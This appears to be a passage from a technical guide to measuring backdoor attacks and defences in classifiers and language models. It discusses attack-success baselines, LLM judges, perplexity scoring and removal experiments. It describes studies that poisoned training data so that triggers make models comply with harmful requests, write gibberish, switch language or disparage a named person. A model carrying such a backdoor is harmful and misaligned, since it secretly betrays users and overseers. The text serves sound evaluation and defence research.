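The two groups roughly agree about syntax but not about style. On SST-2, Cui and colleagues report a reference rate of 29% for style, while Shen and colleagues report 79% to 85% for BERT. On AG's News, Cui and colleagues report 5% and Shen and colleagues 82% to 87%. The groups may have used different rewriting software, target classes or test inputs. The high rates on AG's News are especially puzzling because a model with no backdoor put over four-fifths of the rewritten articles into the same one of four topics, whatever their style.

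The disagreement changes how strong these attacks appear. By Cui and colleagues' figures, the style attack has an ASRD of 48 points on SST-2 and 77 on AG's News, which would make it a strong backdoor. An evaluator therefore can't take a reference rate from another paper, even for the same dataset and the same kind of trigger.

### Whether triggered text keeps its meaning

Cui and colleagues call a triggered text valid if it still means what the original did, and argue that researchers who don't check this will overestimate how well their attacks work. They also found attack success rates of around 20% even when they poisoned none of the training data.

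Their similarity score is a rough guide to the trigger's own effect on the label within one dataset, but a poor one across datasets. On SST-2, the two triggers that changed the meaning most also had the highest ASR on the reference model. Syntax triggers on the HSOL tweets had the lowest similarity in the table, yet the reference model gave the attacker's label to under 8% of them. The reference model's ASR measures the effect more directly, because a rewritten tweet can lose much of its original content and still be plainly hateful, while a small edit can reverse the verdict of a film review.

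Low validity can also make a backdoor look durable. Cui and colleagues planted six attacks using SST-2 and then retrained the models on clean IMDB reviews. Two attacks with similarity scores above 92 fell to ASRs of 17% and 20%. TrojanLM, which adds newly generated sentences to the text, kept an ASR of 93%, but its similarity score was 7. Some of that 93% may be the model responding reasonably to a text whose meaning has changed. Low similarity doesn't fully explain why backdoors survive retraining, though, because another attack kept an ASR of 61% with a similarity score of 89.

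People have to read a sample of the triggered texts and label them without knowing the original labels, because neither similarity nor the reference rate shows whether the correct label has changed. If they choose the attacker's label for a text, the evaluator should not count that text as a success and should report how many such texts there were.

### What the difference can hide

ASRD is an absolute value, so it doesn't show whether poisoning raised or lowered the success rate. Keeping the minus sign would show this. *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling* (Shen, He and colleagues, 2022, led by a different Shen) studies image models that learn by filling in missing parts of pictures, and includes cases where the rate fell. It reports the reference model's rate as ASR-B. With one trigger on CIFAR-10, the reference model gave the attacker's label to 57.61% of triggered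 images and the poisoned model gave it to none. The ASRD is 57.61, which looks like a fairly strong attack, although the attack had the opposite of its intended effect. With a white square as the trigger on another dataset, STL10, the rate was 7.19% for the poisoned model and 13.36% for the reference model.

In the same study, an attack that placed a single trigger at random had an ASR of 53.04% on CIFAR-10, while the reference model's rate was 50.21%. Subtracting the reference rate leaves only 2.83 percentage points to attribute to the backdoor. Subtraction also removes most of the inflation from test inputs that already belong to the target class, because they add about the same amount to both rates.

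A high reference rate creates another problem, because it limits how large the difference can be. If the reference model already gives the attacker's label to 80% of triggered inputs, no backdoor can add more than 20 points. The share of the remaining room that the attack gained takes this into account:

share of remaining room = (backdoored ASR − reference ASR) ÷ (100% − reference ASR)

For the Bible style on SST-2, this is 14.72 of a possible 20.02 points, or 74%. It is 1.49 of 11.45, or 13%, for the poetry style on hate speech, and 99% for syntax on OLID. (Shen, Jiang and colleagues don't calculate these shares, which follow from their published rates.) The Bible attack looks weak by ASRD, but its share of the remaining room shows that it succeeded on most of the sentences that the rewriting alone had not already turned in the attacker's favour.

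This share becomes unreliable when the reference rate is high. At a reference rate of 90%, only 10 points remain, so a 1.5-point error in the difference becomes a 15-point error in the share. Readers therefore need both original rates, with intervals, not just a figure derived from them.

Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) report their results this way in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*. They test image classifiers with a trigger designed to push images towards the target class, so it often fools a clean model too. Each figure is an average over ten training seeds, and the ranges are 95% intervals.

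| Images and intended error | ASR, clean model | ASR, backdoored model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells, one type read as another | 19% ± 2 | 96% ± 1 | 77 points |
| Cars read as trucks | 91% ± 6 | 95% ± 4 | 4 points |
| Tissue, fat read as background | 96% ± 1 | 100% | 4 points |

The last two attacks have the same difference in rate, but it is the largest possible gain for the tissue attack and less than half the largest possible for the car attack. The intervals for the car attack also overlap, so its gain may be due to chance. Eggen and colleagues write that the backdoored model's rate was higher in every case, which is true of the averages but not firmly established for the car attack.

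### Whether the cause matters

An attacker who wants to get a hateful post past a filter has no reason to care whether the post gets through because of a backdoor or an odd writing style. From the attacker's point of view, plain ASR is the right measure because it gives the chance that the attack will work.

Shen and colleagues reply that the right measure depends on what researchers claim. If they present a backdoor attack, they should report ASRD. If they claim only that their inputs fool models, they should compare their ASR with that of attacks made entirely at test time, such as TextFooler, which swaps words until the model makes a mistake. An attacker who can both poison the training data and rewrite the input ought to do better than one who can only rewrite the input.

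The reply offers a persuasive rule for comparing attacks. By their figures, an attacker who rewrites hateful posts as poetry could skip the poisoning and lose only about 1.5 points. The cause also matters to a defender, because cleaning the training data would barely affect that attack but would stop the syntax attack on OLID nearly every time. The attacker should also care whether rewriting changed the correct label. If it made a hateful post harmless, the filter is right to let the post through, and the attacker's message is lost.

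Once the texts with changed labels are removed from the test set, the plain ASR is still useful for estimating the risk to a deployed model, though it doesn't measure the backdoor itself.

### Reference rates in recent work

No one seems to have published a count of how many papers run a reference model on triggered inputs. Some papers from 2026 do run one. Dey and Islam call the reference model's rate on these inputs the "clean-label floor" and warn that success rates for different pairs of classes are not comparable without it.

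*Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (Lee, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) gives a reference rate next to every result for its two classification tasks. In one task, a model decides whether code has a security flaw, and the attacker wants flawed code to pass as safe. The reference rates for five triggers ran from 51% to 63%, mostly because the task is hard and even the clean model is only 63% accurate. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned at random, one attack had an ASR of 60.6%, only 3.9 points above its reference rate of 56.7%. In the other task, recognising whether two pieces of code do the same thing, the reference rates were about 8%.

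Lee and colleagues also see no clear evidence of a backdoor unless an attack's average ASR exceeds the reference rate by more than that rate's standard deviation over repeated training runs. This rule is sensible but lenient, because it ignores variation in the attack's own results. One attack passes with an average of 61.3% against a reference rate of 58.1%, but its three runs had a standard deviation of 4.5 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

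They give no reference rate for a third task, in which the model writes corrected code and the attack succeeds only if the output exactly matches a text the attacker chose. A clean model has practically no chance of producing that text by accident. This justifies leaving out the reference model, but only for targets this specific.

Other recent papers, such as *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025), also define ASR from the backdoored model alone. Syntax triggers are still a standard test, and *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) scores one by its label flip rate, another name for ASR. Reference rates for syntax triggers have ranged from about 4% to 48%, so a reader needs the reference rate for the specific model and dataset.

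As a different control, *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) counts a success only on inputs that the backdoored model labelled correctly before the trigger was added. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) does the same for classification. This excludes ordinary errors but not errors that the trigger would cause in any model. In the first road-sign example, the sticker cut the reference network's accuracy from 90% to 82%, so it must have made the network misread at least 9% of the signs it had read correctly. Under this rule, a network with no backdoor would therefore have an ASR of at least 9%.

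With language models, researchers often run the same model on the same requests with and without the trigger. *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (2026) does this with harmful requests to distinguish a backdoor from a general loss of safety. In one test in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a poisoned model produced the behaviour the attacker wanted on 89% of triggered prompts and on 18% of the same prompts without the trigger. The paper attributes the 18% to the model's willingness to comply with harmful requests. This comparison can't show how much of the rise to 89% the trigger's wording would have caused without poisoning. Measuring that would require running an unpoisoned model on the triggered prompts.

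## Scoring language models that answer in free text

Clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) both compare a classifier's output with a fixed label. But a language model asked to explain wind power could give more good answers than any answer key could list. The attacker's goal also rarely has a single wording, because it is usually a kind of behaviour, such as writing nonsense, switching language, complying with a harmful request or disparaging a particular person.

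Evaluators therefore need a judge, which is a program or language model that decides whether an answer counts as the attacker's behaviour. If J equals 1 when the judge decides that it does and 0 otherwise, the rate over M triggered prompts is:

ASR = (1/M) Σ J(answer to a triggered prompt)

This formula resembles the one for classifiers, but the judge can be wrong, so the score depends on the judge as well as the model. Answers also vary between runs because language models usually pick each token partly at random, so evaluators should report the temperature, which controls this randomness. Several answers to the same prompt are not independent tests.

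### Two meanings of clean accuracy

For language models, researchers use "clean accuracy" and similar terms for two different measurements, which are easier to keep apart under separate names:

capability score = benchmark questions answered correctly ÷ all benchmark questions

clean-behaviour score = untriggered prompts on which the attacker's behaviour does not appear ÷ all untriggered prompts

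The capability score is closer to a classifier's clean accuracy because it counts right answers, often on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The clean-behaviour score measures only the share of untriggered prompts on which the backdoor behaviour does not appear. Some papers instead report the share on which it does, and call it "ASR without the trigger".

Suppose an attacker wants an assistant to recommend a certain brand of phone whenever a prompt contains a trigger phrase. The figures in this example are invented.

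| | Capability score (MMLU) | Clean-behaviour score | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 71% | 99% | 1% |
| Model A | 71% | 70% | 95% |
| Model B | 44% | 100% | 95% |

Model A matches the reference model on MMLU but recommends the phone in 30% of ordinary conversations, which users would soon notice. MMLU doesn't detect this because the model answers each question with only a letter. Model B never mentions the phone without the trigger, so its clean-behaviour score is 100%, but its training has ruined it for most other purposes. The clean-behaviour score doesn't measure that damage, since a model that gave an empty reply to every prompt would also score 100%.

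*On the Privacy of LLMs* treats refusing harmful requests as a measure of normal performance. It defines clean accuracy as the share of correct predictions on clean inputs, but its clean inputs are harmful requests without the trigger, and a refusal counts as correct. TinyLlama scored 98.7% and GPT-2 scored 78.9%, so the paper concludes that TinyLlama better preserved its normal performance. The scores show only that TinyLlama refused more harmful requests, and a model that also refused harmless requests would score just as well.

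Because the paper counts any answer other than a refusal as a success, subtracting its clean accuracy from 100% gives the ASR without the trigger:

| Model | ASR with trigger | ASR without trigger | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 95.2% | 21.1% | 74.1 points |
| Llama-2-7B | 89.5% | 15.8% | 73.7 points |
| Mistral-7B | 89.1% | 21.1% | 68.0 points |
| TinyLlama | 85.7% | 1.3% | 84.4 points |

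GPT-2 has the highest ASR, but TinyLlama's behaviour depends most on the trigger. The test may also have been too small to rank the models. Llama-2-7B's two published scores, 89.47% and 84.2%, match 17 and 16 out of 19 prompts. For 17 successes in 19 prompts, the 95% confidence interval is 67% to 99%.

### Gibberish scored by perplexity

For some behaviours, evaluators can use a statistic instead of a judge. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* describes the largest experiment of this kind. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on text that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. The attacker wanted a model that writes gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

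They measured gibberish by its perplexity, the measure behind the word filter described earlier. If a language model gives the i-th of n tokens a probability of pᵢ, then:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

If a model assigns every token in a text a probability of 1/20, the text has a perplexity of 20, as if each token had been drawn from 20 equally likely ones. Perplexity is low for fluent text and very high for a string of random tokens.

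Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 passages it had not trained on, once without the trigger and once with it added at the end. They scored the attack by how much the average perplexity of the continuations rose when the trigger was added. They counted a rise above 50 as a success because the text was noticeably degraded at that level. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size by the end of training, although those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. With 100 documents, the attack failed. Anthropic, which took part in the work, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

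This score suits a model that has only learned to continue text and can't yet follow instructions. The untriggered continuations provide a baseline, so a model that always wrote nonsense would show no rise. The failed attacks are also a useful check, because adding the trigger to those models' prompts did not by itself produce gibberish.

A rise in average perplexity, however, doesn't measure how often the attack succeeds. Suppose normal continuations have a perplexity of 10 and gibberish has a perplexity of 1,010. A rise of 200 could then mean that only a fifth of the triggered continuations were gibberish. Reporting the share of triggered continuations whose perplexity exceeds a threshold would avoid this ambiguity.

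Perplexity can also be a misleading measure of quality. A model that keeps repeating one word produces useless text with very low perplexity, because the text is easy to predict, while a sensible passage full of rare names may have high perplexity. People should therefore read some of the continuations, especially those near the threshold. The evaluator should also say which model supplied the probabilities, because another model would give the same text a different perplexity.

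### Language switching and harmful compliance

Souly and colleagues scored two other backdoors by counting answers. One made a model switch from English to German, and the other made it comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. They used three scores for both:

| Score | Prompts | Language switching | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | No trigger | Share on which the model does not switch | Share the model refuses |
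| ASR | Trigger | Share on which the model switches | Share the model complies with |
| Near-trigger accuracy | Similar but different phrase | Share on which the model does not switch | Share the model refuses |

Clean accuracy here is the clean-behaviour score. Near-trigger accuracy is 100% minus the false-triggered rate described earlier.

Language switching was chosen partly because it is easy to measure objectively. The result also depends little on the model's capability, whereas a weak model might comply with a harmful request but give an answer too incompetent to be scored as harmful.

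For this test, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on various mixtures of clean and poisoned text. In several runs, ASR reached almost 100% without reducing clean or near-trigger accuracy. When they instead trained on a few batches of only poisoned text, clean accuracy still didn't change, but near-trigger accuracy fell somewhat. Further training on clean text quickly restored near-trigger accuracy, while ASR declined only slowly. A near-trigger test would therefore have found false activations soon after the poisoning but few later, even though the backdoor still worked.

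They also tested one of the poisoned Pythia models on eight standard benchmarks. Every score was within one percentage point of the original model's, so in this case the capability and clean-behaviour scores agreed.

They did not agree in the harmful-compliance test. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model that already followed instructions and refused harmful requests, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer complied. They then picked one poisoned model at random to examine further. It had trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, and had a clean accuracy of 100%, a near-trigger accuracy of 93% and an ASR of 96%. The table shows its results on 100 questions from each of four other tests. The first three measure knowledge and reasoning, and the fourth, XSTest, consists of harmless questions that sound harmful.

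| Test | Original model | Fine-tuned without poison | Fine-tuned with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, correct | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| ARC-Challenge, correct | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| PIQA, correct | 76% | 58% | 69% |
| XSTest, refused | 6% | 29% | 39% |

After fine-tuning, a poisoned model with perfect clean accuracy by one definition had lost 30 points on ARC-Challenge. Ordinary fine-tuning caused the loss, since a model fine-tuned without the poison did worse than the poisoned one on all three capability tests. Souly and colleagues attribute part of the loss to format, because neither fine-tuned model had practised answering with a single letter. Anyone who compared the poisoned model only with the original would have wrongly attributed the loss to the backdoor.

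The last row also casts doubt on the 100%. Refusing is the correct behaviour in the clean test, so a model that refuses too much has an advantage there. This model refused 39% of harmless questions, while the original refused 6%. With only 100 questions, the gap between 29% and 39% could be due to chance. An evaluator who uses refusals to measure clean behaviour should always include harmless requests and report how many the model refuses.

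### Matching the scoring rule to the behaviour

Each kind of behaviour leads to its own scoring errors. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models from six language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and scored four behaviours under four different rules.

In the simplest case, the model has to label a message "safe" or "unsafe", and the trigger makes it label harmful messages safe. A program can check for the word "safe" without judging meaning, but a substring search will also find it inside "unsafe", and an exact match may miss "Safe." or "This message is safe". The evaluator can list every distinct output with its count and have a person label the ones that aren't plainly one of the two words. The evaluator should separately count outputs that give no label, because they are neither correct answers nor successful attacks.

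For harmful compliance, Hughes and colleagues used a classifier based on Llama-2-13B to detect whether an answer carries out the harmful request, together with a search for stock refusal phrases. The phrase search is unreliable by itself because it counts nonsense and evasive answers as compliance, and answers that apologize and then comply as refusals. The classifier can avoid these mistakes but may count an answer as compliance when it sounds helpful but contains nothing usable. People should check the classifier by judging whether each answer in a sample gives what the request asked for. The sample should include apologetic compliance, unusual refusals and empty answers, because the methods are most likely to disagree on these.

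Sentiment is harder to score because it has no clear boundary. Hughes and colleagues used another language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to judge whether each answer showed strong negative sentiment, defined as over-the-top or dramatically pessimistic. A judge given this definition may miss mild but persistent negativity, and may flag a sober answer about a famine. Human labellers need the same definition and should see answers on gloomy subjects as well as cheerful ones. The judge's prompt also includes the user's instruction, so evaluators should remove the trigger from it first. Otherwise the verdict could depend on the trigger instead of the answer.

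In the fourth attack, the trigger is a person, Elon Musk, and the model is supposed to be negative about him whenever he comes up. The judge labels each answer negative, neutral or positive towards him, or "not applicable" if it does not discuss him. The score is conditional on his being discussed:

conditional ASR = answers negative about the person ÷ answers that discuss the person

Counting only answers that discuss the person keeps a generally negative tone from being scored as an attack on him, but the denominator can shrink without readers noticing. Suppose a model discusses him in 12 of 60 answers and is negative about him in 11 of them. Its conditional ASR is 92%, although only 18% of all its answers were negative about him. Evaluators should publish both the number of answers that discuss him and the total number of answers.

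The same problem affects the baseline. Hughes and colleagues used 100 prompts that don't mention him and report rates of 0% for five of the six models. If they again counted only answers that discuss him, those zeros may rest on very few answers, because a model has little reason to bring him up. Human labellers should check separately whether an answer discusses him and whether it is negative about him, since a mistake about whether it discusses him changes the denominator. Some criticism is also accurate, so the evaluator needs to know how negative an unpoisoned model is on the same prompts.

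A stricter scoring rule is not always better, because it can partly measure the model's ability at the task. In *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark of attacks on language models, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested an attack that uses examples in the prompt, instead of training, to make a model multiply its answer to a maths problem by 2.1. They counted how often the extra step appeared and how often the model gave exactly the answer the attacker wanted. On grade-school problems, Llama-2-7B included the step 82.5% of the time but reached the attacker's answer only 8.6% of the time. For the much more capable Llama-3-70B, the rates were 99.2% and 84.4%. The smaller model usually followed the attack, but it solved only 21.2% of the problems correctly even without one, so it rarely had the right number to multiply.

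### Checking a judge against human labels

An evaluator can measure a judge's errors in four steps:

1. Draw answers at random from the backdoored model and a reference model, with and without the trigger.
2. Remove the trigger and anything else that shows which group an answer came from, and shuffle the answers.
3. Have two people label each answer independently from a written definition, record how often they disagree, and then settle the disagreements.
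4. Compare the judge's verdicts with the settled labels, separately for triggered and untriggered answers.

The comparison gives two rates. The detection rate, d, is the share of answers with the attacker's behaviour that the judge flags. The false-alarm rate, a, is the share of other answers that it flags. If the true ASR is r, then:

measured ASR = d × r + a × (1 − r)

r = (measured ASR − a) ÷ (d − a)

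Suppose a judge flags 90% of the responses in which the attack succeeded and 10% of those in which it failed. A true attack success rate (ASR) of 90% would then be measured as 82%, and a true ASR of zero as 10%. Subtracting the second measurement from the first gives 72 points instead of the true 90. Comparing prompts with and without the trigger therefore removes the constant offset from false alarms, but still underestimates the trigger's effect.

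This simple correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates in both conditions. The rates may differ, for example if the judge handles calm, untriggered answers well but often misses mild negativity in triggered ones. The evaluator should then estimate separate error rates for each condition. These estimates are also uncertain. With 100 human-labelled examples of the behaviour, a detection rate of 90% has a standard error of 3 percentage points.

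Each judge needs its own check. ToxScreen's main text names Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the judge of sentiment towards Musk, but its appendix says that Claude Haiku 4.5 produced the headline rates and Llama scored a much larger set of answers, for which Claude would have been too expensive. Hughes and colleagues point out that both judges look for the same thing. The judges could still have different error rates, so comparing their scores requires first measuring how often they agree.

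### The same prompts with and without the trigger

Even with a perfect judge, an ASR means little unless it is compared with the same model's score on the same prompts without the trigger. The table shows ToxScreen's results for harmful compliance in three of its models, using the strongest backdoor for each.

| Model | With trigger | Without trigger | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 64% | 1% | 63 points |
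| Gemma-3-12B | 79% | 45% | 34 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 40% | 0% | 40 points |

The attack on Gemma has the highest ASR of the three but the smallest difference, because the model already complied with nearly half of the harmful requests. The table lists only the strongest backdoor for each model, so a typical attack would probably do less well.

Li and colleagues report both rates for unpoisoned models too. These are their figures for harmful compliance, averaged over five attacks for the backdoored models:

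| Model | Unpoisoned, no trigger | Unpoisoned, trigger | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 10.3% | 89.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 84.5% | 83.2% | 57.6% | 88.9% |

The two backdoored models have almost the same ASR. Llama usually refused harmful requests before the attacks and usually complied afterward when the trigger was present. Mistral already complied with most harmful requests before the attacks, and poisoning raised its compliance rate with the trigger present by less than six points.

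The trigger still makes a 31-point difference in the backdoored Mistral models, but mostly because training made them comply less often without it. It had this effect because the poisoned data also included the same kind of harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals.

The baselines need enough prompts as well. Li and colleagues describe a test set of 120 harmful requests, but the unpoisoned Llama's rates of 10.53% and 15.79% match 2 and 3 out of 19, and no whole number out of 120. If the baseline rests on 19 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its rate on triggered prompts runs from about 3% to 40%. The attack on Llama is strong enough to be clear despite that uncertainty, but a weaker attack might not be.

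When a trigger is a topic, evaluators can't simply delete it from a prompt. The closest substitute is to change only the topic, for example by asking the same question about a different company's founder. Even a large difference between results with and without the trigger doesn't show that the model responds only to that trigger. One of ToxScreen's safety labellers went from 1% to 100% when the trigger was added, but 97% of randomly chosen tokens had a similar effect.

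### What a benchmark average leaves out

Studies of language models now commonly report either ASR with and without the trigger, as Li and colleagues do, or a judge's score together with a capability benchmark. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues took the second approach in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*. They planted backdoors meant to make Llama-2-7B negative or positive about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. GPT-5-nano rated each answer's negativity from 0 to 10, and the researchers divided the ratings by 10 and averaged them.

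The average runs from 0 to 1, as an ASR does, but it doesn't measure the share of answers that were negative. A score of 0.5 could mean that every answer was moderately negative, or that half were extremely negative and the rest not negative at all. The unpoisoned model scored 0.13, so the baseline is 0.13 rather than zero.

The scale also works badly for positive backdoors, because its lowest rating covers any answer with no negativity, so a neutral answer and a gushing one could both score zero. The best positive backdoors lowered the score only from 0.13 to 0.10, and Das and colleagues conclude that positive bias is harder to train into a model. As separate evidence, they report that the positive training answers were harder for the model to predict than the negative ones. But some of the apparent failure may arise because the scale doesn't measure praise. Das and colleagues acknowledge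 that a model judge can be biased, for instance towards longer answers, and leave a comparison with human ratings to future work.

Most attacks kept the model's score on MMLU, the study's measure of damage to the model, within 0.05 of the baseline of 0.46. The exceptions came from one training method, DPO, which teaches a model to prefer one answer over another. With 5% of the training data poisoned, a DPO backdoor against Joe Biden had the highest negativity score in the study, 0.61, but the model's MMLU score was 0.21. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would have scored about 0.25. Another attack, VPI, reached a negativity score of 0.53 on the same topic and left MMLU at 0.46. Averaging over all topics and poison rates makes the DPO attacks look much less destructive than this one was.

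Neither MMLU accuracy nor the negativity score would show that a model had become negative about everything, because MMLU is multiple-choice and the negativity score covers only the chosen topic. Detecting that change requires a clean-behaviour score, which here means rating the model's answers about unrelated people and subjects.

An average over several benchmarks can hide a change in one of them, just as overall accuracy can hide damage to one class. Hughes and colleagues compared their backdoored models with models fine-tuned on the same data without the poison. Average accuracy on four benchmarks stayed within about 2.5 points, but accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, moved by up to 10 points. Backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests lowered it, while those that make a model express negative sentiment raised it. Evaluators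 should therefore publish the score on each benchmark.

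## Scoring a defence that claims to remove a backdoor

Attackers and defenders both want clean accuracy to stay high, but a defender wants the attack success rate (ASR) to fall. Guo and colleagues call a defence successful if it maintains accuracy and brings ASR close to zero. Some defences filter the training data, some change how the model trains, and others retrain a finished model or prune it (delete parts of the network).

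A defence should remove the backdoor and preserve clean accuracy, and it is easy to achieve only one of these. Suppose a backdoor makes the car's road-sign classifier read stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Replacing the classifier with a program that answers "warning" to every image would reduce the ASR to zero, but the car could no longer tell signs apart. Leaving the classifier unchanged would preserve its clean accuracy but also leave the backdoor in place. An evaluator therefore needs both clean accuracy and ASR for the same model, before and after the defence.

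### What defence papers report

Many papers don't report both ASR and clean accuracy. The survey of 183 defence papers by Abad and colleagues covers 2018 to 2025 and draws almost entirely on nine leading AI and security conferences. Its reporting rates imply that at least 17% of the defences from AI conferences and 41% of those from security conferences had a published ASR but no clean accuracy. Some of these defences only detect suspicious inputs or models, and other scores may suit them better. But if a defence changes the model and its clean accuracy isn't reported, readers can't tell whether it removed the backdoor or ruined the model.

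Only nine of the 183 papers reported how stealthy the attacks were in any of the senses described earlier. This matters because a defence that looks for unusual clusters in a network's hidden states may do well against attacks that leave such clusters and miss the rest. About 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, which are small, fairly easy datasets. Only about 20% were tested on ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

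Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, with five attacks and four network designs. They used MNIST, CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes) and ImageNet-1K, and kept the default settings in each defence's published code. On MNIST, some defences looked close to perfect. PDB, which plants a defensive backdoor to counter the attacker's, kept clean accuracy at about 99% and ASR below 10%. Results were worse on CIFAR-100, and on ImageNet-1K only Metasift, which tries to select a clean subset of the training data, worked well.

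The table shows average scores for four defences when the attacker poisoned 1% of the training data. The top row is only a rough baseline because it averages the published no-defence scores over all poison rates and leaves out two attacks that failed on ImageNet-1K.

| Defence | CIFAR-100 clean accuracy | CIFAR-100 ASR | ImageNet-1K clean accuracy | ImageNet-1K ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 74% | 71% | 74% |
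| NAD | 64.5% | 33.2% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| I-BAU | 40.2% | 24.6% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Metasift | 12.3% | 22.7% | 70.8% | 0.2% |
| BadExpert | 82.1% | 73.9% | 76.8% | 57.3% |

Judged only by attack success rate (ASR), I-BAU nearly eliminated the backdoors on ImageNet-1K, but its networks misclassified 98% of clean images. BadExpert preserved accuracy but failed to stop most of the attacks. Metasift was the only defence that succeeded on ImageNet-1K, but it ruined the networks trained on CIFAR-100.

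Abad and colleagues also measured how much each defence's ASR varied between datasets. I-BAU was one of the most consistent, but they point out that its clean accuracy on ImageNet-1K had fallen almost to zero. A defence that ruins the model every time scores well on a consistency measure based only on ASR.

A model that no longer classifies accurately can also have a high ASR. When Guo and colleagues removed one component of their defence, clean accuracy fell from 92% to 16% and ASR rose from 1% to 99%. The network probably gave nearly every image the target label, so the 99% doesn't show that it was responding to the trigger.

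Abad and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the default settings probably made several defences perform worse than they could have in these experiments. The averages also leave out runs that failed or ran out of time, which may explain why BadExpert's clean accuracy is higher than the baseline. PDB didn't finish on ImageNet-1K within the ten hours allowed.

In ten repetitions of one test on CIFAR-100, clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but ASR fluctuated widely for more than half of them. A single run with a low ASR is therefore weak evidence that a defence works reliably.

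Evaluators also need to report the ASR without any defence. On ImageNet-1K, the Narcissus and AdvDoor attacks had an ASR below 2% even when undefended, so a low ASR after a defence would not show that the defence worked.

### Accuracy on triggered inputs

A defended model may stop giving the attacker's label and still be wrong. If the classifier now reads a stickered stop sign as a warning sign, the ASR falls but the car still doesn't stop. To detect this, the evaluator compares the answers on triggered inputs with the true labels:

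accuracy on triggered inputs = triggered inputs given their true label ÷ all triggered inputs

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) call this robust accuracy in *BackdoorBench*, a benchmark with 20 attacks and 32 defences. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) calls it PA and recommends reading it alongside clean accuracy and ASR, because an overly aggressive defence might lower both of those scores.

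If the test set excludes inputs from the target class, no input can count towards both ASR and accuracy on triggered inputs, so the two add up to at most 100%. The remainder is the share of triggered inputs that get a wrong label other than the target. Suppose two defences both reduce ASR to 2%, but accuracy on triggered inputs is 91% after one and 40% after the other. These other errors then make up 7% and 58% of triggered inputs, so the defences are far from equal despite having the same ASR.

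Wu and colleagues found that the remainder tended to be larger on datasets with more classes, and suggest that having more classes makes it harder to restore the right answer. Lower clean accuracy is a simpler explanation for part of this pattern. Their standard network, trained without an attack, had a clean accuracy of 93.65% on CIFAR-10 but only 57.81% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Even a defence that completely undid the attack would leave about 42% of triggered Tiny ImageNet images misclassified.

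This can't explain everything, because the remainder was also larger on a set of German road signs than on CIFAR-10, even though clean accuracy on the signs was 98.11%. The reference model's accuracy on the same triggered inputs is a better yardstick than 100%, because it accounts for the difficulty of the task and for anything the trigger hides.

### Repeating a removal experiment on two language models

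When a model answers in free text, a strict definition of the attacker's behaviour can make a failed defence look successful. For example, in *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. One backdoor made the models give the same word-for-word refusal to any request that began with "Current year: 2024".

Yu and colleagues then identified which attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) did most to set off the backdoor. They tried to stop the behaviour by switching those heads off. They also tried subtracting a "backdoor vector", the sum of the heads' average outputs on triggered prompts, from the model's hidden state at one layer. They report that subtraction could reduce ASR to as little as 0.39%.

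In 2026, an independent researcher repeated both methods on the refusal backdoor, using 256 prompts that were not in the fine-tuning data. The original scoring rule counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained the exact sentence "I am sorry. I cannot help with that". By that rule, the results broadly matched the original ones, and subtraction at the best layer removed about 95% of the backdoor's effect in Llama-2 and 75% in Qwen2.5.

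The answers themselves looked much less like those of a model whose backdoor had been removed. Llama-2's ASR was lowest when the vector was subtracted at layer 20, but there the model answered 69.5% of the prompts with "Sorry. I can not help with that." Under the exact-match rule, all these refusals counted as successes for the defence.

Switching off heads had the same problem. With 32 heads switched off, about 3% of Llama-2's total, the exact-match ASR was 65%, but the model still refused about 99% of the prompts. In 58 of the 256 answers, it changed "I am sorry" to some version of "We are sorry".

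The researcher therefore had another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, sort the answers into good, strange, wrong and refused. The sorted answers gave a behavioural score:

behavioural ASR = 1 − (share of good answers after removal ÷ share of good answers expected)

The expected share is how often the model should give good answers if the trigger has no effect. Dividing by it is fairer to the defence, because neither model was very good even without the trigger. For the backdoor vector, the calculations are:

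Llama-2: 1 − 30.47/65.63 = 53.6%

Qwen2.5: 1 − 20.70/73.83 = 72.0%

Before removal, the behavioural ASR was 100% for Llama-2 and 99.5% for Qwen2.5. The defence therefore lowered it by 46 points and 28 points.

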